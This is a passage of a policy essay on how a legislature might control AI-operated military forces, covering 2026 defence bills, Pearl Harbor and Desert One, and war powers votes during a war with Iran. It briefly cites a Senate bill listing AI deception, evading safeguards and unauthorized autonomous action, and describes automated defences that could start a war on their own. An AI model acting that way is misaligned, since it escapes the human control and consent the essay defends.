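| Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | No autonomous lethal strike without human authorization | No AI authorization of nuclear launches |

Slotkin's rule is the clearest about who must approve a strike. But unless the law requires separate authorization for each target, a commander might approve an attack on a hundred vehicles with one order.

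### Waivers and enforcement

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before use. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy defence secretary waive this review for an "urgent military need". Under the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and its expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not report when it extends a waiver, and they recommend requiring it to do so.

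The Senate bill would write the review process into law but does not directly address waivers. Pentagon lawyers could argue that the old power to waive reviews survives, while members of Congress could reply that a statute overrides a directive. Both sides could accept the text in 2026 without settling whether it allows waivers, and the disagreement could then surface during the next war.

Congress has mostly given itself a right to know what the Pentagon does with autonomous weapons rather than a right to stop it. Earlier defence acts require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The House bill would add a report on the investigation into civilian harm at Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. If that section becomes law, it will give legal force to the request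 for the findings that members made in March.

Presidents interpret such duties narrowly when they apply before an operation. When Trump signed the 2026 act, he objected in the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) to several sections requiring advance notice or certification. He said they covered only cases where notice was feasible and consistent with his powers as commander in chief. A duty to report a waiver afterwards leaves less room for this argument, but the weapon may already have been used by the time the report is made.

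The Senate bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The office, the incident repository and the reviewing officials would share enforcement, but the defence secretary would have authority over all of them. Because one presidential appointee could direct them all, the arrangement lacks the fragmentation that makes a president's control harder.

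Congress can put more pressure on the Pentagon through money. Field notes that the Senate bill restricts travel for some officials until they meet set objectives. That may get an overdue report delivered, but it doesn't give Congress a way to stop a drone.

### Who opposes the rules

The White House opposes section 1524. In its July statement, the Office of Management and Budget objected to "imprecise language", to metrics for qualities that are hard to define and measure, and to constraints on AI systems that advise commanders. It also warned that bureaucracy would discourage innovation and delay weapons that could save American lives. The objection to the metrics has some merit. If a metric counted the seconds an officer spent on each target, officers could satisfy it by waiting before they pressed the button.

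The same statement claims that another section, on reorganizing regional commands, infringes the president's role as commander in chief. It makes no constitutional objection to the AI rules in section 1524, only practical ones.

Others think the bills are too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged both armed services committees to guarantee that service members make the final decision on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) credits members of Congress with steps to regulate military AI but identifies important gaps in the protection of civilians.

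Some legislators who wanted the limits voted against the bills that contained them. Kelly opposed the Senate bill in committee because of its cost and the war with Iran (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Most Democrats opposed the House version, also because of the war, and it passed by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The House had also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill to its version before sending it to the Senate. Putting AI rules in the annual defense bill helps protect them from a veto, as it did for the A-10 ban, but also exposes them to unrelated disputes.

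Neither version appears to have become law. In *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, Phil Huber (2026) reported on 28 November that Congress was still negotiating the final text. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill and military spending together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The bills lapse if Congress does not finish before the new members take their seats on 3 January.

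The government will then be formally divided. Epstein and O'Halloran's findings suggest that a Democratic Congress would write tighter limits, while Volden's model suggests Trump could use his veto to preserve much of the Pentagon's discretion. Democrats have already promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

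### Human judgment or independent verification

Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, explains that the directive's phrase requires broader human involvement in how, when, where and why the military uses a weapon, but not human approval of every shot. A person could assess the area and decide to deploy the weapon, which could then operate by itself. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision would stop the Pentagon from removing humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. On Sayler's interpretation, the provision could require a human only near the beginning of that chain.

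A law could instead require the armed forces to check every AI-generated target against a source that did not use AI, such as a scout's report. The table shows what each rule would probably allow.

| Situation | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Verification from a non-AI source |
|---|---|---|
| A commander sends drones to destroy any enemy vehicles they find in a valley | They may choose and attack vehicles without asking again | They must wait until someone verifies each vehicle |
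| An officer approves an AI-recommended building after ten seconds | Probably allowed, since the phrase sets no minimum time | Forbidden without a separate check |
| The building appears in an old database that people compiled | Allowed if the officer exercised judgment | Allowed if the database counts as a source |
| A missile is 90 seconds from a ship | Automatic defences may fire | Forbidden unless the law exempts defence |

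The school in Minab may illustrate the third situation. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, argued that old information had led Maven to mark the school as a target. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. If Baker is right, an officer who checked Maven's recommendation against the same outdated records would have satisfied the verification rule and still attacked the school. The rule would need to require a recent source independent of the one the AI used.

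Verification would also limit the pace of a war. If an AI system proposed 1,000 targets a day and each check took two people half an hour, checking them all would require 1,000 hours of work a day, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. A force with 25 checkers could attack at most 200 targets a day. Advocates of the rule might welcome that limit, while a commander facing an invasion might consider it disastrous.

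The rule also has vague terms. AI may have sharpened the satellite photograph that a human analyst uses for the check, or a person may have suggested a target that AI then moved to the top of the list. The law would have to specify whether such a photograph counts as a non-AI source and whether such a target counts as AI-generated. But disputes would then be about specific steps that an inspector can trace, whereas almost any procedure can be described as including appropriate judgment.

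### Detail that ages and gaps that someone fills

The main objection to detailed law is that AI changes faster than Congress can legislate. The 2026 defence act required the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Companies release new models many times a year, so some systems could be obsolete before the Pentagon assesses them.

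The act also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department. Basumallik and colleagues warn that this definition may exclude powerful systems with few users. The threshold will make even less sense as automation advances, because a system that commands ten thousand drones might have only a dozen users.

Defenders of detailed laws reply that vague ones only change who makes the choice. Suppose drones encounter 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them hostile. With a strict threshold for firing, they hit 40 hostile vehicles and 5 harmless ones. With a looser threshold, they hit 48 hostile vehicles and 30 harmless ones. Commanders could claim that either setting reflects appropriate human judgment. The drones cannot operate without a threshold, so whoever trains or configures them must decide whether stopping eight more attackers is worth hitting 25 more harmless vehicles.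 Human officers also interpret vague orders, but an engineer's choice would apply to every copy, and lock-in could preserve it.

Some of these provisions should stay relevant longer than others. A rule that a person must be able to halt a weapon applies however the weapon works, but a threshold of 500 users reflects how people use software today. Schiff's bill would adjust to changes in technology by requiring a new review whenever a system's AI capabilities changed significantly. S. 4656, another Senate bill, whose text is on GovInfo, lists behaviour such as deception, evading safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action", which future models could also show.

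Congress could also let the Pentagon set the threshold but require a named official to choose it, record the reasons and report the expected errors to members of both parties on the armed services committees. The official could then adjust it without a new law, and legislators would know what they were allowing. The Senate bill's records of targeting data and logic would help legislators check whether the drones behaved as promised, if Congress could see those records.

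Basumallik and colleagues suggest that any detailed rules should expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revise them. Congress normally passes a defence act every year, which gives it a regular chance to do so. But if a dispute over a war or a voting law held up that year's act, the rules for autonomous weapons could expire while the weapons were still in use.

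## Divided command at Pearl Harbor and Desert One

To show what can happen when it is unclear who is responsible for a military task, advocates of a single chain of command usually cite the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and the failed rescue of American hostages in Iran in April 1980. Official inquiries criticized the command arrangements in both cases. Whether they also count against sharing authority between a president and a legislature depends on where authority was divided.

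### Two commanders in Hawaii

In 1941 the US War Department ran the Army and the Navy Department ran the fleet, each under a cabinet secretary who answered only to the president. In Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army's forces, whose main task was to protect the fleet in harbour. Neither commander could give the other orders. They worked by "mutual cooperation", dividing the tasks by agreement and consulting each other about the rest.

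Under their agreement, the Navy would fly long-range patrols to look for an enemy fleet, while the Army ran the radar and most of the anti-aircraft guns and fighters. According to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*, an Army board that investigated the attack thought the plans' main weakness was that they did not take effect in time. The board also found that the Army had trouble working out which of three admirals was responsible for what. One of them, Patrick Bellinger, held six posts at once.

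The two services could cooperate well in planning. Earlier in 1941, Bellinger and his Army counterpart, Major General Frederick Martin, had jointly predicted that the most likely and most dangerous attack on Oahu would come from the air, probably from carriers. The Army board concluded that responsible officials from Washington to Hawaii had expected an air attack, although most of them later testified that they had not. ibiblio's *Critical Period* reproduces this part of the board's report.

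### What each man thought the other was doing

The two departments sent Hawaii separate warnings, which did not always agree. On 16 October the Navy warned its fleet commanders that Japan might soon attack. The Army's staff disagreed, so the War Department told Short that it expected no abrupt change in Japanese policy, according to an Army history in the online library ibiblio.

On 27 November the Navy Department sent Kimmel a message that began, "This despatch is to be considered a war warning", and told him to deploy defensively. Short received a different message from General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, which the National Archives' *Prologue to Pearl Harbor* (2018) reproduces. Marshall warned of "hostile action possible at any moment" but wanted Japan to commit the first overt act. He ordered Short to carry out whatever reconnaissance and other measures Short thought necessary,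 without alarming the public.

Short could choose among three levels of alert. The first guarded against sabotage, the second against air attack, and the third against invasion. The second would have activated the air warning centre, armed the fighters, launched long-range patrols and deployed the anti-aircraft guns, according to an ibiblio account of the Pearl Harbor attack. Short chose the first and reported that he was preparing against sabotage. Nobody in Washington challenged him, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference*.

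General Short thought Marshall's order about reconnaissance was badly worded, since long-range patrols were the Navy's job. He assumed the Navy was flying them, but it was not. Kimmel had too few patrol planes to keep up a search in every direction for weeks, and he was saving them for the missions in his war plan. The Navy did not tell Short that it wasn't flying the patrols, and he did not ask.

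Kimmel assumed that the Army was on full alert with its radar operating. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995), a later review of both men's conduct, found that he never asked Short in detail about his plans. On 2 December Kimmel learned that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, but he didn't tell Short. The first official inquiry found that in the ten days before the attack the two commanders had not discussed what the warnings meant, according to Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*.

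On the morning of 7 December, each service received a clue that the other lacked. At 7:12 a naval watch officer learned that the destroyer *Ward* had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance. At about the same time, an Army private, Joseph Lockard, telephoned the information centre to report a large formation of planes on his radar. An intelligence study in the files of the CIA (1946) puts the planes 130 miles from Oahu when the radar detected them.

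The only officer at the centre, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was there for training. Time reported that he thought the planes were American bombers due from the West Coast and in effect told Lockard to forget them. The centre needed help from both services to tell friendly planes from hostile ones, but the Navy had not yet assigned anyone to it. The bombing began at 7:55 and killed more than 2,400 Americans.

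### What one commander could have changed

A joint committee of Congress carried out the fullest inquiry and published its findings in *Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946). The committee faulted Kimmel and Short for failing in their duties in light of the warnings and "the principle of command by mutual cooperation" (quoted in Air Force Magazine, 2016). It blamed them for not making that system work, but it also wanted the system replaced, and recommended immediate action to ensure unity of command at all military and naval outposts, according to a July 1946 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online archive. Washington had already put the Navy in charge of all forces in Hawaii ten days after the attack.

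A single commander would probably have known whether anyone was searching the sea, because he would have commanded the patrol planes. He could also have staffed the information centre from both services. He would still have had too few planes to search everywhere, and it is much less clear that he would have expected an attack on Hawaii that week.

Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic reason to doubt that a single commander would have done better in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). On her account, one commander would still have had to pick out the few *signals*, the clues that pointed to the attack, from the *noise*, the far larger number that pointed somewhere else or nowhere. Japanese convoys were heading for Southeast Asia, Japanese agents were watching many ports besides Pearl Harbor, and carriers had dropped out of radio contact before without attacking anyone. In one intercepted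 telephone call to Japan, a member of the Mori family in Honolulu discussed flights, searchlights and ships, but also which flowers were in bloom. Short saw the transcript the night before the attack and could not make sense of it.

A single commander in Hawaii would still have lacked the information that Washington withheld, including some intelligence from decoded Japanese messages. The Army board thought Hawaii could not have unity of command until Washington did. Even offices within the same service did not always share what they knew. The congressional committee found that the Navy's war planners and intelligence officers worked together very badly, although both answered to the same admiral.

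American forces in the Philippines suffered a similar disaster on the same day, with much more warning. About ten hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, Japanese aircraft caught General Douglas MacArthur's planes on the ground at Clark Field and destroyed about half of his heavy bombers. The defence of the islands was not fully unified, because MacArthur did not command the fleet based there. But he did command the bombers, the fighters and the airfields, so a single chain of command had hours to protect the planes and failed to do so.

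### A rescue force with too many deputies

The force that tried to rescue the hostages in Iran had a single commander, Major General James Vaught, but the confusion began below him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), written by six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway, reconstructs what went wrong. Militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and were holding more than 50 people. Under Vaught's plan, eight helicopters would fly nearly 600 nautical miles from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to Desert One, a refuelling site in the Iranian desert. C-130 transport planes would bring fuel and the rescue troops there, and the helicopters would then carry the troops towards Tehran.

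The Joint Chiefs already had a plan for organizing such a force, but they adopted only parts of it and improvised the rest. A Marine officer believed he was in charge of the helicopters. Vaught may have thought otherwise, since he directed much of the early helicopter training through an Air Force general supposedly there as a consultant on Iran. Another Air Force officer supervised the C-130 training and learned just before the mission that he would also command at Desert One. Nobody commanded the Navy's part of the force as a whole. To preserve secrecy, each group saw only the parts of the plan it needed.

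Vaught had decided that at least six working helicopters must reach Desert One for the mission to continue. On the night of 24 April 1980, one crew abandoned its helicopter after instruments indicated a possible crack in a rotor blade. A second helicopter lost important instruments in a dust cloud and turned back. A third reached Desert One with a hydraulic fault that its crew could not repair, which left five working helicopters. The commander on the ground radioed Vaught, who told Washington that he intended to abort, and President Carter agreed.

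As the force prepared to leave, one helicopter moved to let another refuel and struck a C-130 loaded with troops, killing eight men. The survivors left in the remaining planes and abandoned five undamaged helicopters.

### What the Holloway group blamed

The group found that more helicopter breakdowns than expected and poor visibility on the way to Desert One directly caused the abort. It also concluded that no single action had caused the failure and that none of its proposed changes would have guaranteed success. The table gives the group's judgement on the main problems.

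| Problem | What happened | The group's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Some pilots at Desert One did not know who was giving them orders | Better arrangements there "would not have influenced the outcome" |
| Secrecy | The pilot who turned back did not know that the weather was clear at Desert One | He would probably have continued, and one more working helicopter would have let the mission proceed |
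| Equipment | A warning light led a crew to abandon its helicopter, though no blade of that model had ever cracked | A crew that knew this could have made a better-informed decision |
| Numbers | The carrier launched eight helicopters | An unconstrained planner would probably have wanted at least ten |
| Weather | No C-130 guided the helicopters through the dust | A guide would most likely have got the sixth working helicopter to Desert One |

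If each helicopter independently had an 80% chance of reaching Desert One in working order, the chance of having at least six would be 80% with eight helicopters and 97% with ten. The real benefit of two more would have been smaller, because the dust threatened all of them at once.

The command arrangements may have contributed indirectly to the abort. Similar blade warnings had occurred in training, and the group thought an established squadron with its own staff might have investigated them. Weather forecasters knew suspended dust was possible but had no direct contact with the pilots, who were surprised by it. A full rehearsal would probably have exposed the command weaknesses, but the planners avoided one to preserve secrecy.

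In *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*, Odom thought Holloway's group had been too polite. Odom, who advised Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, blamed both the Joint Chiefs and rivalry between the services. He thought confusion over air operations helped explain why no competent air staff had checked how many helicopters the mission needed. He held Defense Secretary Harold Brown ultimately responsible for the weak task force and accepted some blame himself for encouraging confidence in the operation.

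Odom's criticism deserves some weight because Holloway's group reported to the same Joint Chiefs who had overseen the planning. But even by Odom's account, poor command mattered mainly because it led to poor preparation. The evidence does not show that the mission failed because two commanders gave contradictory orders.

Congress tried to correct these weaknesses, which had also appeared during the invasion of Grenada in 1983. The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 ran the chain of command from the president through the defence secretary to the combatant commanders, and gave each commander clearer authority over the forces the services assigned to him. Congress also required a Special Operations Command, which the Department of Defense's *Failed Iran Hostage Rescue Continues to Teach Lessons 45 Years Later* (2025) counts among the lessons of the failed rescue.

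### Divided commanders and divided civilians

In both cases, *operational command*, the authority to assign tasks to forces and direct them in the field, was divided. *Civilian authority* is the power to decide whether and why to use those forces, and on what terms. Kimmel and Short belonged to different departments, but President Roosevelt was in charge of both and could have put one man in command of Hawaii before the attack. Carter approved the rescue and reported to Congress afterwards. No legislator gave the pilots a conflicting order or delayed their launch. Both times, the president was already the "single hand" that Hamilton wanted for directing a war.

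Sharing civilian authority can even help unify operational command. A congressional committee recommended unity of command in 1946, and Congress passed Goldwater–Nichols forty years later, despite opposition from Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and several service chiefs. A president could have made some of the same changes by order, but the services had resisted joint command under presidents of both parties.

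Advocates of a single chain of command can reply that Congress had helped to keep the services apart. It gave the Army and Navy separate departments and budgets, and its members protected the services they favoured, including the Marine Corps. Divisions among civilian principals may therefore keep military commands divided for decades. This argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence about how laws and budgets shaped the forces, which the events of one night in Iran cannot provide.

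Pearl Harbor and Desert One were both failures, so they also cannot show how often divided command fails. Successes are harder to count because officials seldom hold a public inquiry when two commanders cooperate and nothing goes wrong.

### What an AI-operated force could repeat

Pearl Harbor and Desert One count against some forms of divided control much more than others. Neither is a close precedent for a mission that a president and a legislature must both approve but one commander carries out. They are much closer precedents for putting parts of the force under separate commanders to prevent a coup, as Forethought suggests in one of its two arrangements. The president and legislature would then have to make sure that someone was responsible for every necessary task.

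Suppose two automated fleets guard a coast. The first fleet's software does not search the northern waters because its plan assigns them to the second fleet, which has moved its drones south for another mission. When no reports of enemy ships arrive from the north, the first fleet's software treats their absence as evidence that the sea is empty. Short made the same mistake about the Navy's patrols, and it did not require disloyalty or disagreement over policy.

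Engineers could require each fleet to report regularly which areas it has searched, even if it has found nothing. If a report failed to arrive, the other fleet would treat the area as unsearched and send drones to look. The fleets would sometimes waste fuel searching the same water twice. Kimmel and Short could have exchanged such reports by telephone, but officers can forget to send reports or hesitate to question a fellow commander. Software would send the reports and follow up on missing ones automatically.

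Constant reporting is harder in enemy territory, where a radio signal can reveal a drone's position. The helicopter crews in Iran kept radio silence for that reason, and the pilot who turned back did not know how many others were still flying. A drone following a sensible rule for protecting itself could turn back when it has no information that the mission cannot spare it. Planners would need to decide in advance how much secrecy to give up so that drones can receive that information.

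Some of the problems at Desert One should be easier to solve with machines. A drone can check a digital signature instead of having to recognize an officer in the dark, and developers can rehearse a mission thousands of times in simulation without assembling the force where a spy might see it, though they would still have to think to include the dust in the simulation. At Pearl Harbor, a shared network could have put the Navy's submarine report beside the Army's radar sighting without placing both services under one commander.

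A shared network would not necessarily have corrected Tyler's mistake. American bombers were due that morning, so a program that knew their schedule might also have classified the Japanese planes as friendly. Two independently developed programs might disagree and give an officer a reason to check. A force can have several independent sources of warning under a single commander who must act on them.

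## Whether legislative consent can keep pace with machine-speed conflict

A legislature might well delay a force's response in a war that machines fight in minutes, although Congress did not delay the defence of Pearl Harbor or the mission to Desert One. The gridlock objection to shared control is that legislators need days to vote even when they agree, and they often disagree. An enemy who knew that a force could not fire without a vote would try to win before the vote. The White House made a milder version of this argument in July 2026, when it urged Congress to reject two resolutions against the war with Iran. It said that protecting the country required "the ability to act decisively", according to KIRO 7's *House again passes a resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*.

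### Legislative and military clocks

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a US president who sends forces into fighting that Congress has not authorized must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop using the forces within 60 days unless Congress authorizes the fighting. On paper, Congress can therefore end a war by not acting. The 60 days start when the president submits the report or when it is due, whichever is earlier, so a president who takes the full 48 hours has 62 days (Anderson, 2026, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*). The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need to keep fighting to withdraw safely.

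Military deadlines are much shorter. The Cipher Brief reported that the Pentagon's planned interceptor has only 90 seconds to hit a missile before it may release decoys and several warheads. Software can spread almost as quickly. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes, without anyone directing it. The table compares these times with how long Congress has taken. The missile flight times are approximate.

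| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Interceptor must hit a missile after its launch | 90 seconds |
| Slammer worm infects most vulnerable computers | 10 minutes |
| Missile from a submarine near the coast reaches its target | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Intercontinental missile flies between Russia and the United States | 30 minutes |
| Congress declares war after Pearl Harbor, 1941 | 1 day |
| President's report to Congress falls due | 48 hours |
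| Congress passes an authorization after the September 2001 attacks | 3 days |
| Senate first votes on the war with Iran, 2026 | 4 days |
| Unauthorized fighting must end | 60 days after the report, or 90 with the extension |
| Both chambers direct a withdrawal from the war with Iran | 115 days |

A president is also too slow for the fastest of these events. Suppose an interceptor must hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. If sensors need 30 seconds to confirm the launch and the interceptor needs 50 seconds to reach the missile, ten seconds remain to reach the president, explain the situation and get an answer. Even a nuclear attack from another continent leaves little time once officers have confirmed it and briefed the president. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

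When a decision must be made in less than a few minutes, even a president is too slow, so the alternative to legislative consent is a machine carrying out an instruction that somebody wrote beforehand. Writing that instruction can take months, so a legislature has time to take part. One person's speed is an advantage only when there are between a few minutes and a few days to decide, because a president can respond in that time but Congress probably can't.

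### How a machine could start a war

In 2019 the international lawyers Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray published *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*. They thought governments would inevitably use AI systems to help decide whether, when and how to use force. They expected the systems to make some of these decisions more accurate, but warned that governments might also misuse them, by accident or to justify aggression.

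*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) builds on this work and describes two ways AI could influence a decision to go to war. The first is automated self-defence. Two countries' underwater drones might react to each other until they were fighting, or a program might respond to a cyber attack with one of its own. A machine would then have started the war, although officials had only told it to defend itself. The second is a system that makes predictions or recommendations while a human still decides. People tend to trust computer output, so leaders may leave the judgement to the system without meaning to.

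Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable". They base this forecast on how widely AI has spread in other fields and on the advantages governments expect from it. Their distinction matters for a legislature whenever this happens. A legislature that funds an automated defence without examining what triggers a response may have consented to a war it never discussed. A prediction can also make a decision look urgent when there is time to deliberate. If a system tells the president that an enemy will probably attack within six hours, he has a reason not to wait for Congress, and few legislators can check the prediction.

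### Starting, answering and widening

Speed matters more in answering an attack than in starting or widening a war. A defender may have only seconds to respond because the attacker chooses when to strike, while a country that starts or widens a war normally chooses the time.

American law makes roughly this distinction. In the *Prize Cases* of 1863, the Supreme Court recognized that a president may repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress, so the decision that most often has to be made at machine speed does not require legislative consent. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* summarizes a session at which Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, cited the ruling. He thought it did not cover the 2026 war, because officials had declined to substantiate any imminent threat from Iran.

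If expecting an attack counts as being attacked, a president can describe almost any war as defence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio first said that the United States had struck Iran to get ahead of an Israeli attack. A day later he said that the president had "determined we were not going to get hit first", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Congress became an afterthought in the war with Iran* (2026).

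### What the war with Iran left time for

The 2026 war did not begin at machine speed. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening strikes followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning and that American forces had moved into position over the previous 30 days. On 24 February, Rubio briefed the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees). Trump gave the final order at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, according to California Insider's *How Operation Epic Fury Unfolded*, and the strikes began about ten hours later. Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight* reported that Rubio tried to telephone all eight leaders before the attack and reached seven.

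The White House said it notified the Gang of Eight before the US-Israeli strikes, but nobody asked the eight for their consent. Two members of the House had planned to force a vote the following week on restricting strikes against Iran, according to Mediaite's *WH Says 'Gang of Eight' Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *'Just Beginning'* (2026), a Military.com article. Trump's report reached Congress on 2 March, the third day of the war.

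Congress could have debated the 2026 war with Iran while American forces were moving into the region. In January 1991 it authorized war against Iraq less than a week before the bombing began, and it left the date to the president. The best objection is that a vote in 2026 would have deprived the attackers of surprise, which probably mattered because the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. But a similar authorization need not have revealed the date, and Iran could already see the largest American build-up in the region since 2003.

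The war also widened slowly enough for Congress to vote. After a ceasefire on 7 April, the United States began a naval blockade on 13 April and a mission to protect merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz on 4 May. Strikes resumed on 7 July. But once US warships were in the strait, Iranian forces attacked them more than ten times in two days, and the warships fired back. Congress could have voted on whether to send the ships, but not on each shot. If the ships were automated, choosing where to send them would largely determine whether they fought.

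These events show that the decision to start the war, its most important decision, left ample time for consent. They are weaker evidence about an attack by a country of equal strength, which could come without a month to prepare.

### How the votes ended

Once the war had begun, Congress voted quickly and often. The Senate first voted on 4 March, according to Bomboy (2026) in *Does the War Powers Resolution debate take on a new context*. By November it had voted 15 times that year on motions to end military operations, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations*. The table lists the main votes in both chambers.

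| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Result for the measure against the war |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Senate | Rejected, 47–53 |
| 5 March | House | Rejected, 212–219 |
| 19 May | Senate | Advanced, 50–47, but later stalled |
| Early June | House | Adopted |
| 23 June | Senate | The House's measure adopted, 50–48 |
| 23 July | House | A new measure adopted, 214–208 |
| 23 July | Senate | A separate measure rejected, 47–49 |
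| September | House | Another measure adopted, 220–204 |
| 24 September | Senate | An earlier House measure rejected, 49–50 |
| 19 November | Senate | The House's September measure rejected, 48–51 |

The June vote was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces from hostilities (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). Trump ignored it. The vote was on a *concurrent resolution*, which does not go to the president for signature. Under the War Powers Resolution, such a vote requires him to withdraw the forces, but presidents of both parties have called that provision unconstitutional. They can cite *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot bind the executive without giving the president a chance to veto the measure.

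A *joint resolution* does go to the president and would be binding, but he can veto it. If a president had to get consent before attacking, he would need a majority in each chamber, but once he has attacked without it, his opponents need two thirds of each chamber to stop him. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects the Democratic majorities won in the midterm elections to fall well short of the votes needed to override a veto.

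The 60-day limit was supposed to avoid this problem by ending the war unless Congress acted. Hegseth told senators that the clock "pauses, or stops" during a ceasefire, according to KPLC's *War in Iran hits 60 days, War Powers Resolution questioned* (2026). On 1 May, the day the limit expired, Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated" with the ceasefire and that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April. But the blockade was still in force, and on 19 April American forces had fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine.

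Anderson considers the argument weak because the law also covers situations where fighting is imminent, but he points out that earlier administrations also treated breaks in the fighting as resetting the clock. Trump sent a new notification when strikes resumed in July, according to CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*. Even a new clock would have run out in early September unless another pause had stopped it. In November, Senator Josh Hawley voted against a withdrawal partly because he thought the current operation did not count as "hostilities".

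The votes therefore support only half of the gridlock objection. Congress was divided, but it voted quickly enough, and the deadlock restrained those who wanted to stop the war more than the president who had started it. An automated force could increase the president's advantage by doing even more in the days before Congress can react.

### Consent in advance

A legislature can keep pace with machine-speed conflict by consenting to actions before a crisis, under stated conditions. It might allow a force to destroy any missile heading for American territory, and separately allow strikes on the launcher if the missile kills someone. The same list of permitted areas, targets and weapons that would define escalation could also define what the legislature has approved.

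In December, Senators Tim Kaine, Tammy Duckworth and Jeff Merkley proposed something similar for the war with Iran. Their amendment, described in Fakti.bg's *Senate Democrats Seek to Halt Funding for War with Iran*, would bar the Pentagon from spending existing or new funds on force against Iran without authorization, except to answer an attack on the United States or its service members, evacuate citizens, gather intelligence or give allies certain kinds of support. Congress has not agreed to it.

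Lawyers can argue about these exceptions after the event, but software needs an answer before it acts. If a drone attack kills a soldier, the exception clearly covers shooting down the next drone. It is less clear whether it covers a strike a week later on the factory that built the drones. *Democrats’ Plan to End Funding for Iran War Leaves Open What Comes* (Kelly, 2026) quotes Damian Murphy of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, as saying that it was hard to write language an administration "can't drive a truck through".

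Critics of advance consent fear that it becomes open-ended authority to use force, and there is good evidence for this in American history. In 2001 Congress authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. During Trump's first term, officials suggested that this authorization might cover Iran because some members of al-Qaeda had dealt with Iranians. When the administration killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, it instead cited the authorization for the 2002–03 confrontation with Iraq, which was by then more than 17 years old. Congress did not repeal the Iraq authorization until late 2025.

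Those authorizations permitted a president to fight, but he could still decide not to. If engineers turn the conditions into an automatic trigger, the force attacks whenever its sensors report that the conditions hold, even if they are wrong. Suppose a warning network has 100 stations, and each independently reports a false attack once in 10,000 days on average. The chance of at least one false report within a year is 97%. A false report wastes a missile if the automatic response is to launch an interceptor, but it could start a war if the response is to bomb the supposed attacker.

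Both problems suggest that legislatures should give broad advance consent only for interception, as with the defence exemption from the asymmetric authority rule. Permission to destroy weapons in flight is hard to stretch into permission for a different war. Permission to retaliate should name the enemy and the targets. It should also normally leave the final decision to a person, because retaliation can usually wait longer than interception.

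### A committee that can meet in minutes

For decisions that allow minutes or hours, Congress could let a small committee consent on its behalf. The Gang of Eight, which has four members from each party, would be an obvious model. A rule requiring five votes would ensure at least one from each party. If each member has an independent 90% chance of being reached within ten minutes, the chance of reaching all eight is 43%, while the chance of reaching at least five is 99.5%. A rule requiring all eight would therefore fail often, as Rubio's seven successful calls suggest.

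Five available members might still refuse or disagree, and an attack that disrupted communications could make several unreachable at once. The committee would also depend on intelligence supplied by the president. If he told its members that an attack was imminent, they could not consult their colleagues about secret evidence. Unless their own staff could check the warning, they might approve a war that the full Congress would reject.

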